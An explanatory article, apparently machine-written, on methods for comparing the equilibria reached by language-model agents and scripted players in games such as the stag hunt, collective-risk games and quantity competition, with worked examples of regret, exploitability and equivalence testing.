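# Whether language-model agents reach the same equilibria as scripted players in games

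## What does it mean for two kinds of player to reach the same equilibrium?

Game theory studies situations in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that such situations can end in outcomes that none of the parties intended. For decades, researchers have simulated these situations using computer programs as players. Such a program is called a scripted player because its moves follow a rule that someone wrote before the game began, such as "do whatever the other player did last time".

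More recently, researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. A language-model agent has no written rule for choosing its moves. Instead, software sends the model the game's rules and the history so far, then reads a move from its reply. People already let such agents make decisions that affect others. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, mention budget allocation, shared computing and negotiations over common resources. It would be useful to know whether the findings from decades of scripted simulations of such settings still hold when language models make the moves.

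An equilibrium is, roughly, a combination of choices in which no player has reason to change their own choice if the others keep theirs. Players can fail to reach one. Many games have several equilibria, so two groups can each reach one and still end up with very different choices.

### The stag hunt

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each combination of actions is for each player. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) represents a two-player game as a triple (A₁, A₂, u), where A₁ and A₂ are the players' sets of actions and u assigns a pair of payoffs to each pair of actions. A strategy is a player's full plan for choosing actions. In a game played once, it is either a single action (a pure strategy) or a probability distribution over actions (a mixed strategy).

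Two hunters, A and B, decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and earn 4 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone earns nothing. A hunter who goes after a hare earns 3 whatever the other does.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 0, B: 3 |
| A hunts hare | A: 3, B: 0 | A: 3, B: 3 |

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. The best response to a stag hunter is to hunt stag, which earns 4 instead of 3, and the best response to a hare hunter is to hunt hare, which earns 3 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can earn more by changing only its own strategy. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The mismatched pairs are not, because either hunter would do better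 by switching alone.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4. Going for the stag then yields 3/4 × 4 = 3 on average, the same as going for a hare, so neither hunter gains by changing. John Nash showed in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise.

The three-quarters figure also measures how risky it is to hunt the stag. A hunter who thinks the partner is 70% likely to cooperate should take the hare, even though both would be better off with the stag. The stag equilibrium has higher payoffs and the hare equilibrium is safer, but the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't rank them. Theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which equilibrium players reach.

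An action is dominated if some alternative earns the player more whatever the others do. Neither action in the stag hunt is dominated, but changing one payoff makes stag dominated. Suppose a player who hunts hare while its partner hunts stag earns 5 instead of 3. Hare then earns more than stag whether the partner chooses stag (5 against 4) or hare (3 against 0). The only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare and earn 3, although both would earn 4 if they hunted stag. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the most heavily studied game in the field. Dominated actions are useful to experimenters because a player that cares only about its own payoff should avoid them without having to guess anything about its partners.

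### Play that never settles

Suppose the hunters meet repeatedly, and each follows a script with a sensible-looking rule of choosing the best response to the partner's last move. In the stag hunt, this means copying that move. If both scripts start with the same move, whether stag or hare, they repeat it forever.

If A starts with stag and B with hare, each copies the other's last move, so they swap choices every round and never match. The pair never reaches an equilibrium, even though each later move is a best response to the partner's previous one. Each script alternates between earning 0 and 3, for an average of 1.5, half of what it would earn by always hunting hare.

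The mismatch persists because both scripts revise at once. If they take turns, it disappears after one move, and both hunt hare if the stag hunter revises first or stag if the hare hunter does. When this kind of alternating play settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, analysed turn-taking best responders in two-player games with random payoffs and n actions per player. When the two players' payoffs are independent of each other, such a game has on average one pure equilibrium, while the length of the longest cycle typically grows in proportion to the square root of n. When both players always receive the same payoff, turn-taking always leads to a pure equilibrium.

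The stag-hunt cycle also ends if each script revises with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats its own last move, a rule theorists call best response with inertia. If that probability is one half, there is a one-half chance each round that exactly one of two mismatched scripts revises, after which they match for good. This takes two rounds on average, and the scripts are equally likely to settle on stag or hare. More generally, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that among games with a pure equilibrium, the share in which this rule might fail to find one shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

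Scripted players do not always reach an equilibrium. If language models settle on hunting stag in a game where scripts that copy other players keep cycling between choices, the two kinds of player have ended differently, but the scripts have not reached an equilibrium. If the scripts revise their choices at random, their endings can vary between runs (a run is one complete game), so the language models' results have to be compared with the spread of scripted endings over many runs.

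### Why repetition multiplies the equilibria

*Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes a repeated game as one in which the rules stay the same from round to round and only the history grows. A strategy therefore has to specify a move for every history that could arise, so there are far more strategies than in the single game. In a ten-round stag hunt, two hunters could agree to hunt stag on odd rounds and hare on even ones. Any timetable they agree on is an equilibrium, because neither gains by deviating in any round. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such timetables, not counting equilibria that rely on threats.

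Threats add more equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each hunter chases the stag until the partner takes a hare, then takes hares in every later round. A hunter who cheats earns 5 in that round and 3 in each later one, instead of 4 in every round. If the chance of another round is always at least one half, cheating does not raise the hunter's expected total payoff, so two hunters who would take hares in a single game can hunt stag in equilibrium. Always taking hares is still an equilibrium too.

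The collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues used also has many equilibria, but with more players. Six players hold 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they did not pay. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability p. Huynh and colleagues proved that if p is below 1 and players do not randomise, there are only two kinds of equilibrium: nobody pays anything, or the pool reaches exactly 120 and no player pays more than 40p. If the pool misses the target, anyone who paid would have done better to keep the money, and if it overshoots, somebody could have paid 2 less. At p = 0.9 the cap is 36 units, so six players paying 20 each are in equilibrium, and so are five players paying 24 each while the sixth pays nothing. Two groups that both reach the target may therefore have divided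 the cost very differently.

### The scripts and the prompt

The practice of playing scripts against one another goes back to around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited other researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every program played every other. The winner was tit-for-tat, a very short program by Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It won again in a second, larger tournament, whose entrants had seen the results of the first. Experimenters still use tit-for-tat and its variants as standard opponents.

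Scripted players differ in what their rules take into account. A fixed rule, such as "pay 2 in every round", ignores the other players. An adaptive rule, such as tit-for-tat, responds to their moves. An equilibrium calculator solves the game beforehand and plays its part of the solution.

A script labelled adaptive can behave like a fixed one. One of Huynh and colleagues' adaptive scripts pays 2 in the first round, and afterwards pays the allowed amount nearest to the average of what the other five players paid in the previous round. When five of these scripts played with one language model, each script averaged four payments of 2 from the other scripts and one payment of 0, 2 or 4 from the model. The average was 1.6, 2 or 2.4, and the nearest allowed amount was always 2, so the scripts paid 2 in every round whatever the model did.

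Calculators have a difficulty of their own in games with several equilibria. In a stag hunt, a calculator programmed to pick the highest-payoff equilibrium hunts stag, and one programmed to pick the safest hunts hare. When the two play each other, they fail to coordinate in every round because each plays its part of a different equilibrium.

A language-model agent takes more steps than a scripted player to produce a move. In the experiments of Huynh and colleagues, each seat received its own prompt in every round, in a separate call with nothing carried over from earlier calls. The prompt contained the rules, the seat's position, the round number, the money left and every seat's past payments, along with instructions to end the reply with a line consisting of the word CONTRIBUTION and one of the allowed amounts. A program read the move from that line. If the line was missing, the program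 used the last allowed amount named in the reply; if there was none, or the reply had reached its length limit, the program queried the model again, up to three times. Only two replies in 187,000 decisions lacked the line.

Researchers can work out what a scripted player would do after any history of play by reading its script. They have to estimate a language model's strategy from samples of its replies in the situations they test, and the same prompt may produce different replies.

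### Four ways to arrange the comparison

The most direct comparison replaces every scripted player with a language model and keeps the game the same. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, using a game in which 20 players on a network build industry and weapons, attack their neighbours and draw down a shared stock of natural resources. If the stock runs out, everybody loses. In some runs all the players were rule-based, and in others all were copies of gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. The researchers gave the rule-based players fixed preferences for production and attack, drawn at random for each run. They then selected the 1% of rule-based runs closest to each language-model experiment in resource levels and attack rate.

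The selected scripts reproduced some of the overall curves, but not how the models' behaviour shifted between versions of the prompt. Even the match on the curves is weak evidence, because the scripts were selected after the fact as the closest 1%. This shows that some script could have produced such a curve, but not that scripts generally end where the models do. Bhandary and colleagues also sorted endings into extinction, domination and coexistence, none of which is in itself a Nash equilibrium.

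Full replacement has another limit in self-play, where copies of one agent fill every seat. An agent that weighs the stakes can produce the same record as one that repeats a habit. For example, two players who always hunt stag out of habit make the same choices as two who have worked out that stag is the best response.

Putting one model in a game with scripts separates these cases, because the best response to known scripts can be calculated. Huynh and colleagues put one model beside five identical scripts and computed the best response by trying all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of the model's own moves. But even when the model plays its best response, the group may not be in equilibrium. Beside five scripts that always pay 4, the best response is to pay nothing, and the pool still ends at 200, far above 120. Any one of the scripts would have kept more if it could have paid less. This arrangement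 therefore tests only whether the model plays a best response, which is one half of the definition of equilibrium.

Mixing scripts and models in varying numbers can reveal tipping points that trials with only one kind of player would miss. Suppose ten hunters pair off at random, and a hunter does better hunting stag than hare only if at least seven of the other nine hunt stag. With two hare hunters in the group, the other eight still do better hunting stag, but with three, each of the other seven would do better to switch to hare. Huynh and colleagues varied the numbers in this way, though with pairs of models instead of models and scripts. They ran 1,500 games, covering ten pairs, one to five seats for the first model in each pair, and three levels of risk, with ten games for each combination. Such results can also be used to build an empirical game, a payoff table estimated from matches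 in which each whole agent counts as one strategy.

In the remaining arrangement, the two kinds of player each play against the same third group instead of each other, and the experimenter compares their results. Huynh and colleagues did this with five models, each of which faced the same four kinds of scripted partner at the same five levels of risk. The computed best response serves as an ideal scripted player in the same position. Because the partners are the same, a large enough difference in results must come from the players being compared. These results don't show how the two kinds would play together, since a model and a script can each do well against a third party and still fail to coordinate with each other in a stag hunt.

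### What the two kinds of player must have in common

We can learn little from any of these arrangements unless both kinds of player face the same game, which is harder to ensure than it seems when one follows a script and the other a prompt.

Differences in information are the most frequent confound when comparing the two kinds of player. Bhandary and colleagues told their language models that green energy would restore the shared resources, which was false. A script that reads no description of the game cannot be misled in this way, so any gap between the two populations mixes a difference in decision-making with a difference in what the players had been told. The scripts also chose targets based on their neighbours' industry and weapons, while in half of the exploratory runs the models could not see their neighbours' holdings. There were almost three times as many attacks in the 48 runs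 with this information as in the 48 without it, and the share of the resource stock left at the end was 22.6% rather than 3.5%.

Models may also bring in outside information. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* that the classic games may already be in the models' training data, so a good result could reflect recall. An experimenter can change the story and numbers of a stag hunt, but cannot be sure that a model won't still recognise it.

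The legal moves must match too, and the program that reads the replies is part of the game because it determines which move each reply counts as. If it counts every unreadable reply as "hare", a model that often garbles its answers will seem to have settled on the safe equilibrium. Two irregular replies in 187,000 are too few to matter, but a few per cent would be a problem. Messages also count as moves, so if the models may talk and the scripts may not, the models are playing a game with an added stage of cheap talk (non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs).

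Memory is easy to overlook because scripts need so little of it. Tit-for-tat uses one past move, whereas a model's memory is whatever the experimenter puts in the prompt. When Bhandary and colleagues gave the same model a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been about its planned attacks, the share of the resource stock that survived rose from 40% to 54% when the prompt did not mention lying, and from 46% to 61% when it permitted lying. A researcher comparing a one-move script with a model that has a full history could easily mistake the effect of the longer record for an effect of the model's reasoning.

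The goal is perhaps the least visible of the conditions. An equilibrium calculator maximises its own payoff by construction. The basic prompt of Huynh and colleagues never told the model what to aim for, and it did say that the group "must" reach the target. At zero risk of catastrophe, where paying is a dominated action, most models paid anyway. Neutral wording changed little, and an added opening that told the player to care only about its own cash changed a great deal, as the average payments per seat show (out of 40 units, ten games of self-play per figure):

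| Model | Basic prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, most of the distance from the payoff-maximising benchmark at zero risk arose because the models had not been told the goal. Grok 4.20 kept paying nearly everything it had even after the goal was stated, so this explanation does not fit it. Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing of the goal, and another might change the figures again.

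Finally, the players have to start from the same position. In the stag hunt, the opening moves of copying scripts determine every later move. An experimenter who sets the scripts to open with stag, but lets the models choose their own opening, has therefore fixed the scripted players' result before the first round. It is better to start both kinds of player from the same recorded history, or to vary the opening across runs. The starting position also includes where each player sits. In the mixed groups of Huynh and colleagues, each model's seats formed one block that stayed in place through all ten games of a given line-up, so the effect of the model cannot be separated from the effect of the seat within a single line-up.

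## How can one tell that play has reached an equilibrium?

After both kinds of player have played the same game, the experimenter can use the record of every move to measure how close play came to an equilibrium. The usual measures differ widely in what they can rule out. The differences are clearer in a game in which players choose quantities than in the stag hunt, because a player can miss the equilibrium by a little or by a lot.

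Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make. The more they make in total, the lower the price. A firm that makes x when the two firms together make X earns 12x − xX. If the rival makes y, this payoff equals (12 − y)x − x², which is highest at x = (12 − y)/2, the firm's best response to y. Both firms are best responding only when each makes 4, and each then earns 48 − 32 = 16.

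Both firms would earn more if they both made less. Their combined payoff, 12X − X², is highest when X is 6, so if they split this equally, each makes 3 and earns 36 − 18 = 18. But a firm whose rival makes 3 can make 4.5 and earn 54 − 33.75 = 20.25, so 3 each is not an equilibrium of the single game.

### Averages and steadiness

The easiest check is to measure how far the average move is from the one theory predicts, but this can be badly misleading. If one firm makes 2 units and the other makes 6, the average quantity is 4 and the average payoff is 16, as in equilibrium. Yet either firm could earn more by changing its output alone, the first to 3 or the second to 5.

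Averages can also mislead about a single player. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable choice, so in equilibrium both players randomise. With one set of payoffs, each action should come up half the time, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched that rate across all the prompts. But in all 1,440 of its replies in one of the two roles, it picked whichever action the prompt listed first, so anyone who saw the prompt could have predicted its move. Those choices split evenly because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts.

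Even exact equilibrium play will deviate from the predicted average by chance in a finite sample. Foster calculated that, with the number of replies collected from each commercial model, such play would produce an average error of 1.9 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was off by 2.2 points when it could call a random-number tool, so its choice frequencies were about as close to equilibrium as a sample of that size could show.

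A researcher can also measure how steady play is, for instance by counting how many rounds at the end of a run pass without anyone changing their move. Steadiness does not show that play is at an equilibrium. Two firms that make 3 each in every round are steady, although either could earn 2.25 more in any round by making 4.5. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, saw two agents built on Google's Gemini Pro leave the equilibrium of a similar game and settle at the joint optimum. In matching pennies, equilibrium play never settles on one move, so a player who keeps repeating a move is steady but easy to beat.

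### Dominated actions

Some moves are mistakes whatever the player believes about its rivals. In the quantity game, making more than 6 is dominated by making 6, because the best response is 6 when the rival makes nothing and falls as the rival makes more. If the rival makes y, a firm that makes 7 earns 35 − 7y, which is always less than the 36 − 6y it would earn by making 6.

A dominated-action test can therefore rule out equilibrium play, but passing it is only weak evidence of equilibrium, since every quantity from 0 to 6 passes, including the equilibrium and the joint optimum.

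The test becomes stricter if the players can count on each other to pass it. A firm that expects its rival to make at most 6 should never make less than 3. If both firms know this, neither should make more than 4.5, and then neither should make less than 3.75. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leaves only 4. But each step requires a further assumption about how the other player reasons, so a firm that makes 5 may simply doubt that its rival has thought things through.

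In repeated games, the test works only for actions that are dominated in the game as a whole. Cooperating is dominated in a single prisoner's dilemma, for example, but it is sensible against tit-for-tat when many rounds remain. In the games of Huynh and colleagues, paying into the pool when there was no risk of catastrophe was dominated in the whole game, because nothing that happened later could repay the money.

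### Regret

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by its best response than by what it did. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) define player i's regret as

regretᵢ(σ) = maxₛ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

Here σ is the set of strategies the players use, σᵢ is player i's strategy, σ₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and uᵢ is player i's average payoff. The maximum is over every strategy s that player i could have used. Regret is zero for every player exactly when play is a Nash equilibrium, so unlike the measures above, it tests the definition directly.

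In the quantity game, a firm's regret equals the square of the distance between its quantity and its best response. At the joint optimum, each firm's quantity is 3 and its best response is 4.5, so its regret is 1.5² = 2.25.

| Quantities | Average quantity | Payoffs | Regret of each firm | Largest regret | Sum of regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 8 and 24 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
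| 3 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 18 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 6 and 3 | 4.5 | 18 and 9 | 2.25 and 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Researchers commonly turn the players' regrets into one number in one of two ways. Wellman and colleagues take the largest. If nobody could gain more than some small amount ε by changing strategy alone, the players are in an ε-equilibrium, which is a useful notion for noisy data. Others add the regrets, which distinguishes the last two rows of the table, where the largest regret is the same. But the sum grows with the number of players. Twenty players with a regret of 0.1 each have the same sum as one player with a regret of 2 and nineteen with none, although the first group is much closer to equilibrium when measured by the largest regret. It is best to report both figures, as shares of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff doubles the regrets.

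Regret also depends on whether the strategies cover one round or the whole game. Suppose the two firms play repeatedly and use the same kind of threat as the hunters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: each produces 3 until the other cheats, then produces 4 forever. Cheating gains 2.25 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so it is unprofitable if the chance of another round is always at least 9/17, or about 53%. Producing 3 each then has a regret of 2.25 in the single game and zero in the repeated one.

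To tell which case applies, the experimenter has to know how the rival would have responded to cheating, which a record of unbroken cooperation doesn't show. If the rival is a language model, the experimenter has to write cheating into the history and sample the model's replies. If everyone knows which round is the last, the rival can't respond to cheating in that round, so making 3 in it has a regret of 2.25.

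### Opponents built to take advantage

A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order plays each a third of the time, as equilibrium requires. No fixed move does better than any other against those frequencies, so regret calculated from them is also zero. But an opponent who notices the order can win every round by playing the move that beats the next one. A player's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent would earn against that player than at equilibrium. That opponent can use the whole history of play, so exploitability reflects patterns in the order of moves, which averages leave out.

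One way to find such patterns is to look at the order of moves. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports a rock-paper-scissors tournament between six language models, with 50 rounds per pairing. The researchers sorted each player's transitions between rounds into three types: repeating the last move, switching to the move that beats it, and switching to the move that loses to it. A player that cycles from rock to paper to scissors always switches to the move that beats its last one, while a player that randomised evenly would make each type of transition a third of the time.

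Foster found a similar problem in models instructed to choose repeatedly between two options, each with probability one half. When the models could see their own past choices, five of the six picked the named option between 49% and 55% of the time. But they switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch in half. Each of Gemma 4's 48 sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each option. Fair coin flips would produce that split in only about 12 of 48 sequences.

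Researchers who can see the probability that a model assigns to each possible move can also build an opponent that counters the most likely one, as in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025). In rock-paper-scissors, models further trained to behave as assistants were more predictable in some rounds than models without that training were in any round. An ordinary rival would not see these probabilities, so this is a stricter test than ordinary play.

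Otherwise, researchers can train an opponent by trial and error. If the agent under test never changes, finding the best response to it involves only one learner, which standard methods handle well. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes such opponents for Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself. These opponents earned about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), language models trained to pursue their own rewards learned to exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated too readily when set to low reasoning effort. A trained opponent's gain is only a lower limit on exploitability. If it is small, the agent may be hard to exploit, or the training may have missed a weakness.

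Estimates of how much an opponent can gain can also be too high. Suppose a player chooses each move in ten rounds of matching pennies by tossing a fair coin, and the experimenter then finds the fixed move that would have done best against those tosses. On average, that move would have won 6.2 of the ten rounds, although no move beats a fair coin in the long run. Foster avoided this error by randomly splitting the replies to each prompt into two halves, choosing the opponent's best response on one half and measuring its payoff on the other. Even when the models could use the random-number tool, opponents gained about 4% to 14% over their equilibrium payoff against four of the six models.

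In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, whatever the opponent gains, the player loses. In the quantity game, one firm's gain need not equal the other's loss. If a firm always makes 3, a rival that makes 4.5 earns 20.25 and leaves it with 13.5, less than the 16 it would earn in equilibrium. If a firm always makes 6, its rival's best response is to make 3, which earns the rival 9 and the firm 18. Both firms fail to best respond, but only the one that makes 3 earns less than it would in equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, then, a study of exploitability needs to report the agent's losses as well as its opponent's gains.

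### Treating whole agents as strategies

Some games have too many possible moves for these calculations. A language model that bargains in words can say almost anything at any point, so nobody can search all its alternatives for the best response. Empirical game-theoretic analysis avoids this problem by treating each agent as a single strategy. The players in the resulting game are people whose only decision is which agent to send.

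Researchers first choose the agents to analyse, here one language model and one script. In a large system, they also have to decide which interactions to treat as games. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) divided the interactions of farmers along a river into two-player games over water between neighbours and one fishing game among all the farmers.

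Next, the researchers run many matches for every combination of agents and average each agent's payoffs. In a game with two interchangeable seats, two agents give three pairings: model with model, model with script, and script with script. The number grows quickly with more seats and agents, reaching 210 line-ups for six seats and five agents. Suppose that two models earn 5 each when they play each other, two scripts earn 2 each, and when a script plays a model, the script earns 6 and the model 3.

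| | Rival sends the model | Rival sends the script |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from sending the model | 5 | 3 |
| Payoff from sending the script | 6 | 2 |

The researchers then solve this table like any other game. If the rival sends the model with probability p, sending the model earns 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p on average, and sending the script earns 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p. Both earn 4 when p = 1/2, so it is an equilibrium for each side to send the model half the time and the script half the time. There are also two equilibria without randomising, in which one side always sends the model and the other always sends the script.

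The payoffs in the table are averages over a limited number of matches, so the equilibrium computed from them is uncertain. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of matches at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats and keeping the number of matches for each pairing the same. They must draw whole matches, because the moves within a match depend on one another. They then recompute the averages, solve the table again, and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the solutions shows how much the equilibrium depends on which matches were sampled. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues used this method for a table of bargaining agents in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*.

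Small errors in the payoffs can greatly change the equilibrium. If the script's true payoff against the model is 5.5 instead of 6, models make up two thirds of the mixed equilibrium instead of half. If it is below 5, the model is the better choice against either rival, and the script drops out. With twenty matches whose payoffs have a standard deviation of 3, the 95% range for this payoff runs from about 4.7 to 7.3, so the equilibrium share of models could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

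Wellman and colleagues give a formula for how many matches are enough. If payoffs lie between 0 and 10, about 1,015 matches per pairing guarantee, with 95% probability, that all four payoffs in the table are within 0.5 of their true values. The formula allows for the largest possible variation in payoffs, so fewer matches will often be enough. In their test on simulated auctions, 100 runs per combination of strategies produced many false equilibria, which steadily disappeared as the number of runs rose to 1,000.

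An equilibrium among whole agents can be far from an equilibrium inside the game. Suppose one agent in the quantity game always produces 3 and another always produces 5. Two agents that produce 3 earn 18 each, two that produce 5 earn 10 each, and in a mixed pair the larger producer earns 20 and the smaller 12. The mixed equilibrium is again half and half, with an average payoff of 15 and an average quantity of 4. Yet in every possible match, both players could have earned more by producing a different quantity. An agent that always produces 4 would earn 16 against this mix, so the mix is no longer an equilibrium once the table includes that agent.

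The half-and-half result establishes that someone who has to choose between these two agents, and expects rivals to mix them evenly, has no reason to prefer one. This is useful because people who deploy language models usually choose between a few products and leave the individual moves to the model. The result holds only for the agents in the table. Wellman and colleagues note that adding more agents can raise the regret of a given mix but never lower it.

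### When two endings count as the same

Suppose a researcher runs the quantity game ten times with scripted players and ten times with language models, and the average quantity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds. The scripts average 4.0 and the models average 3.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to +0.6. It includes zero, so a standard test finds no significant difference. But it also includes −1, which is the difference between the joint optimum and the equilibrium. Ten runs of each kind are therefore too few to determine whether the models are playing the equilibrium or cooperating fully.

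To claim that the endings are the same, the researcher has to show that any difference is too small to matter. An equivalence test starts with a tolerance, say 0.25 units of quantity in either direction. The researcher then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the models produce at least 0.25 units too little and the other to rule out that they produce at least 0.25 units too much.

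The researcher should base the tolerance on how much payoff a firm forgoes when play is off equilibrium. If both firms are 0.25 away from the equilibrium in the same direction, each has a regret of 0.14, which is less than 1% of the equilibrium payoff. The researcher must also set the tolerance before seeing the results, because one chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to fit them. Showing equivalence this precisely would take about 275 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of passing the test, assuming the same variation between runs and no true difference.

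Foster's results show that failing to detect a gain from exploiting a model does not establish that the model has reached equilibrium. With the random-number tool, Foster found no statistically significant gain from exploiting two of the six models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. But Luna's choice frequencies were still off by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with the 1.9 expected from exact equilibrium play. Foster also collected only ten replies per prompt from each commercial model, a quarter as many as from each model run on local hardware, which makes a real gain harder to detect.

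In games with several equilibria, the test has to cover where play ended as well as how much regret the players had. A group that always hunts stag and a group that always hunts hare both have zero regret, even though they play in opposite ways. Researchers can compare the share of runs that end in each equilibrium, but this comparison needs large samples too. If all twenty runs with language models end with everyone hunting stag, the data are still compatible with other endings occurring in up to 14% of runs.

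## Where do groups made up only of language models settle?

When every player is a language model, researchers compare the outcome with the theoretical equilibrium, a rule-based version of the same game, or human behaviour. Groups of language models often match one of these benchmarks but not the others.

### Firms that hold back

The two Gemini Pro agents that left the equilibrium in Yao and colleagues' study were playing the quantity game from the previous section, with 15 in place of 12. A firm that makes x when total output is X therefore earns 15x − xX. In equilibrium, each firm makes 5 and earns 25. If the firms maximize their combined profit, each makes 3.75 and earns about 28.1. The agents ran in separate sessions, so neither could read the other's reasoning.

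In the run the researchers describe round by round, both firms started with an output of 5. In round 2, one firm cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5, so the first earned a profit of 24 and its rival earned 30. The rival then cut back too, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75. When the researchers forced one firm up to 5.625, the best response to 3.75, the other raised its output to 5. It returned to 3.75 when they forced its rival down to 2.5.

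Whether the agents cooperated depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their profit "for THIS round only" played best responses and converged to the equilibrium, as a best-response script would. Agents told to maximise their total over all rounds changed their moves slowly, and their behaviour depended on their random opening moves. Yao and colleagues wrote a third kind of prompt to get cooperation. They print an example for a related resource-sharing game, with instructions to bid well below the equilibrium, match a rival who bids low and punish one who bids high. Three trials of ten rounds each ended close to the best joint outcome.

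A script following these instructions would also cooperate with a copy of itself, so those trials mostly show that Gemini Pro can carry out a strategy it has been given. The quantity game might be better evidence, but Yao and colleagues do not print its cooperative prompt, so it is unclear how much of the agents' restraint came from that prompt.

### Does the written reasoning explain the play?

Yao and colleagues conclude that fairness is central to the agents' behaviour, based on the reasoning the agents wrote out before answering (their chain of thought). The evidence for this conclusion is mixed.

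In the resource game, two agents each pay their own bid and split a resource worth 2 in proportion to the bids. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. At one point, an agent that had bid 0.1 against its rival's 0.2 decided to stay at 0.1. It mentioned equalising the two profits, but it argued mainly that it was already earning 0.566, more than the 0.5 it had started with, and would earn 0.90 if its rival came down to 0.1. A selfish player who expects the rival to follow could reason the same way.

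The end of the quantity game also suggests self-interest. One firm raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round a firm produced 5.25, which is exactly the best response to 4.5. This fits a player that cooperates only while its rival can still punish it. An agent that cared about fairness for its own sake would have as much reason to hold back in the last round as in any other.

Yao and colleagues also turned the reasoning into a formula. In their model, each agent maximises its own profit plus θ times its rival's profit, minus a penalty for any gap between the two quantities, weighted by γ. If both weights are zero, the agent plays its best response, and if both firms have θ = 1, they reach the joint optimum. For a firm making x₁ against x₂, the weights must satisfy

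15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ − γ(x₁ − x₂) = 0

Each move gives one equation for two unknown weights, so some pair of weights will fit almost any move. Yao and colleagues interpret the response of 5 to the forced 5.625 as θ = 0 and γ = 1, a dislike of inequality. But θ = −1/9 and γ = 0, a mild wish to hurt the rival, fits equally well. So does a rule of returning to the equilibrium quantity, which is 5, after a rival cheats.

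Yao and colleagues' rule for how θ changes over time does not match the values they report. The rule sets θ to at most the share of rounds remaining, and lowers it further if the rival has produced more than the cooperative amount. θ should therefore always be below 1 after the first round, but they report θ = 1 for both firms in round 5. The rule also gives both firms the same θ in round 2, because both produced 5 in round 1, but the reported values are 0.4 and 0.

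Two other findings support the fairness account better. In larger groups, agents that saw only total output behaved erratically, although a firm needs only that total to work out its profit. When one firm valued output slightly more than the other, the two still behaved symmetrically. They switched abruptly to best responses only when the gap became large. Both findings suggest that the agents compare themselves with individual rivals. Fairness isn't the only explanation, though, because a script that copies its rival's quantity would behave in much the same way.

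A more direct test would keep the payoffs fixed, remove or rewrite the passages about fairness before the agent chooses its quantity, and see whether the quantity changes. If it didn't, the passages would accompany the agent's choice without affecting it. Yao and colleagues did not run such a test, so their study shows that the agents wrote about fairness while they cooperated, but not that fairness made them cooperate.

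### High prices and costly wins

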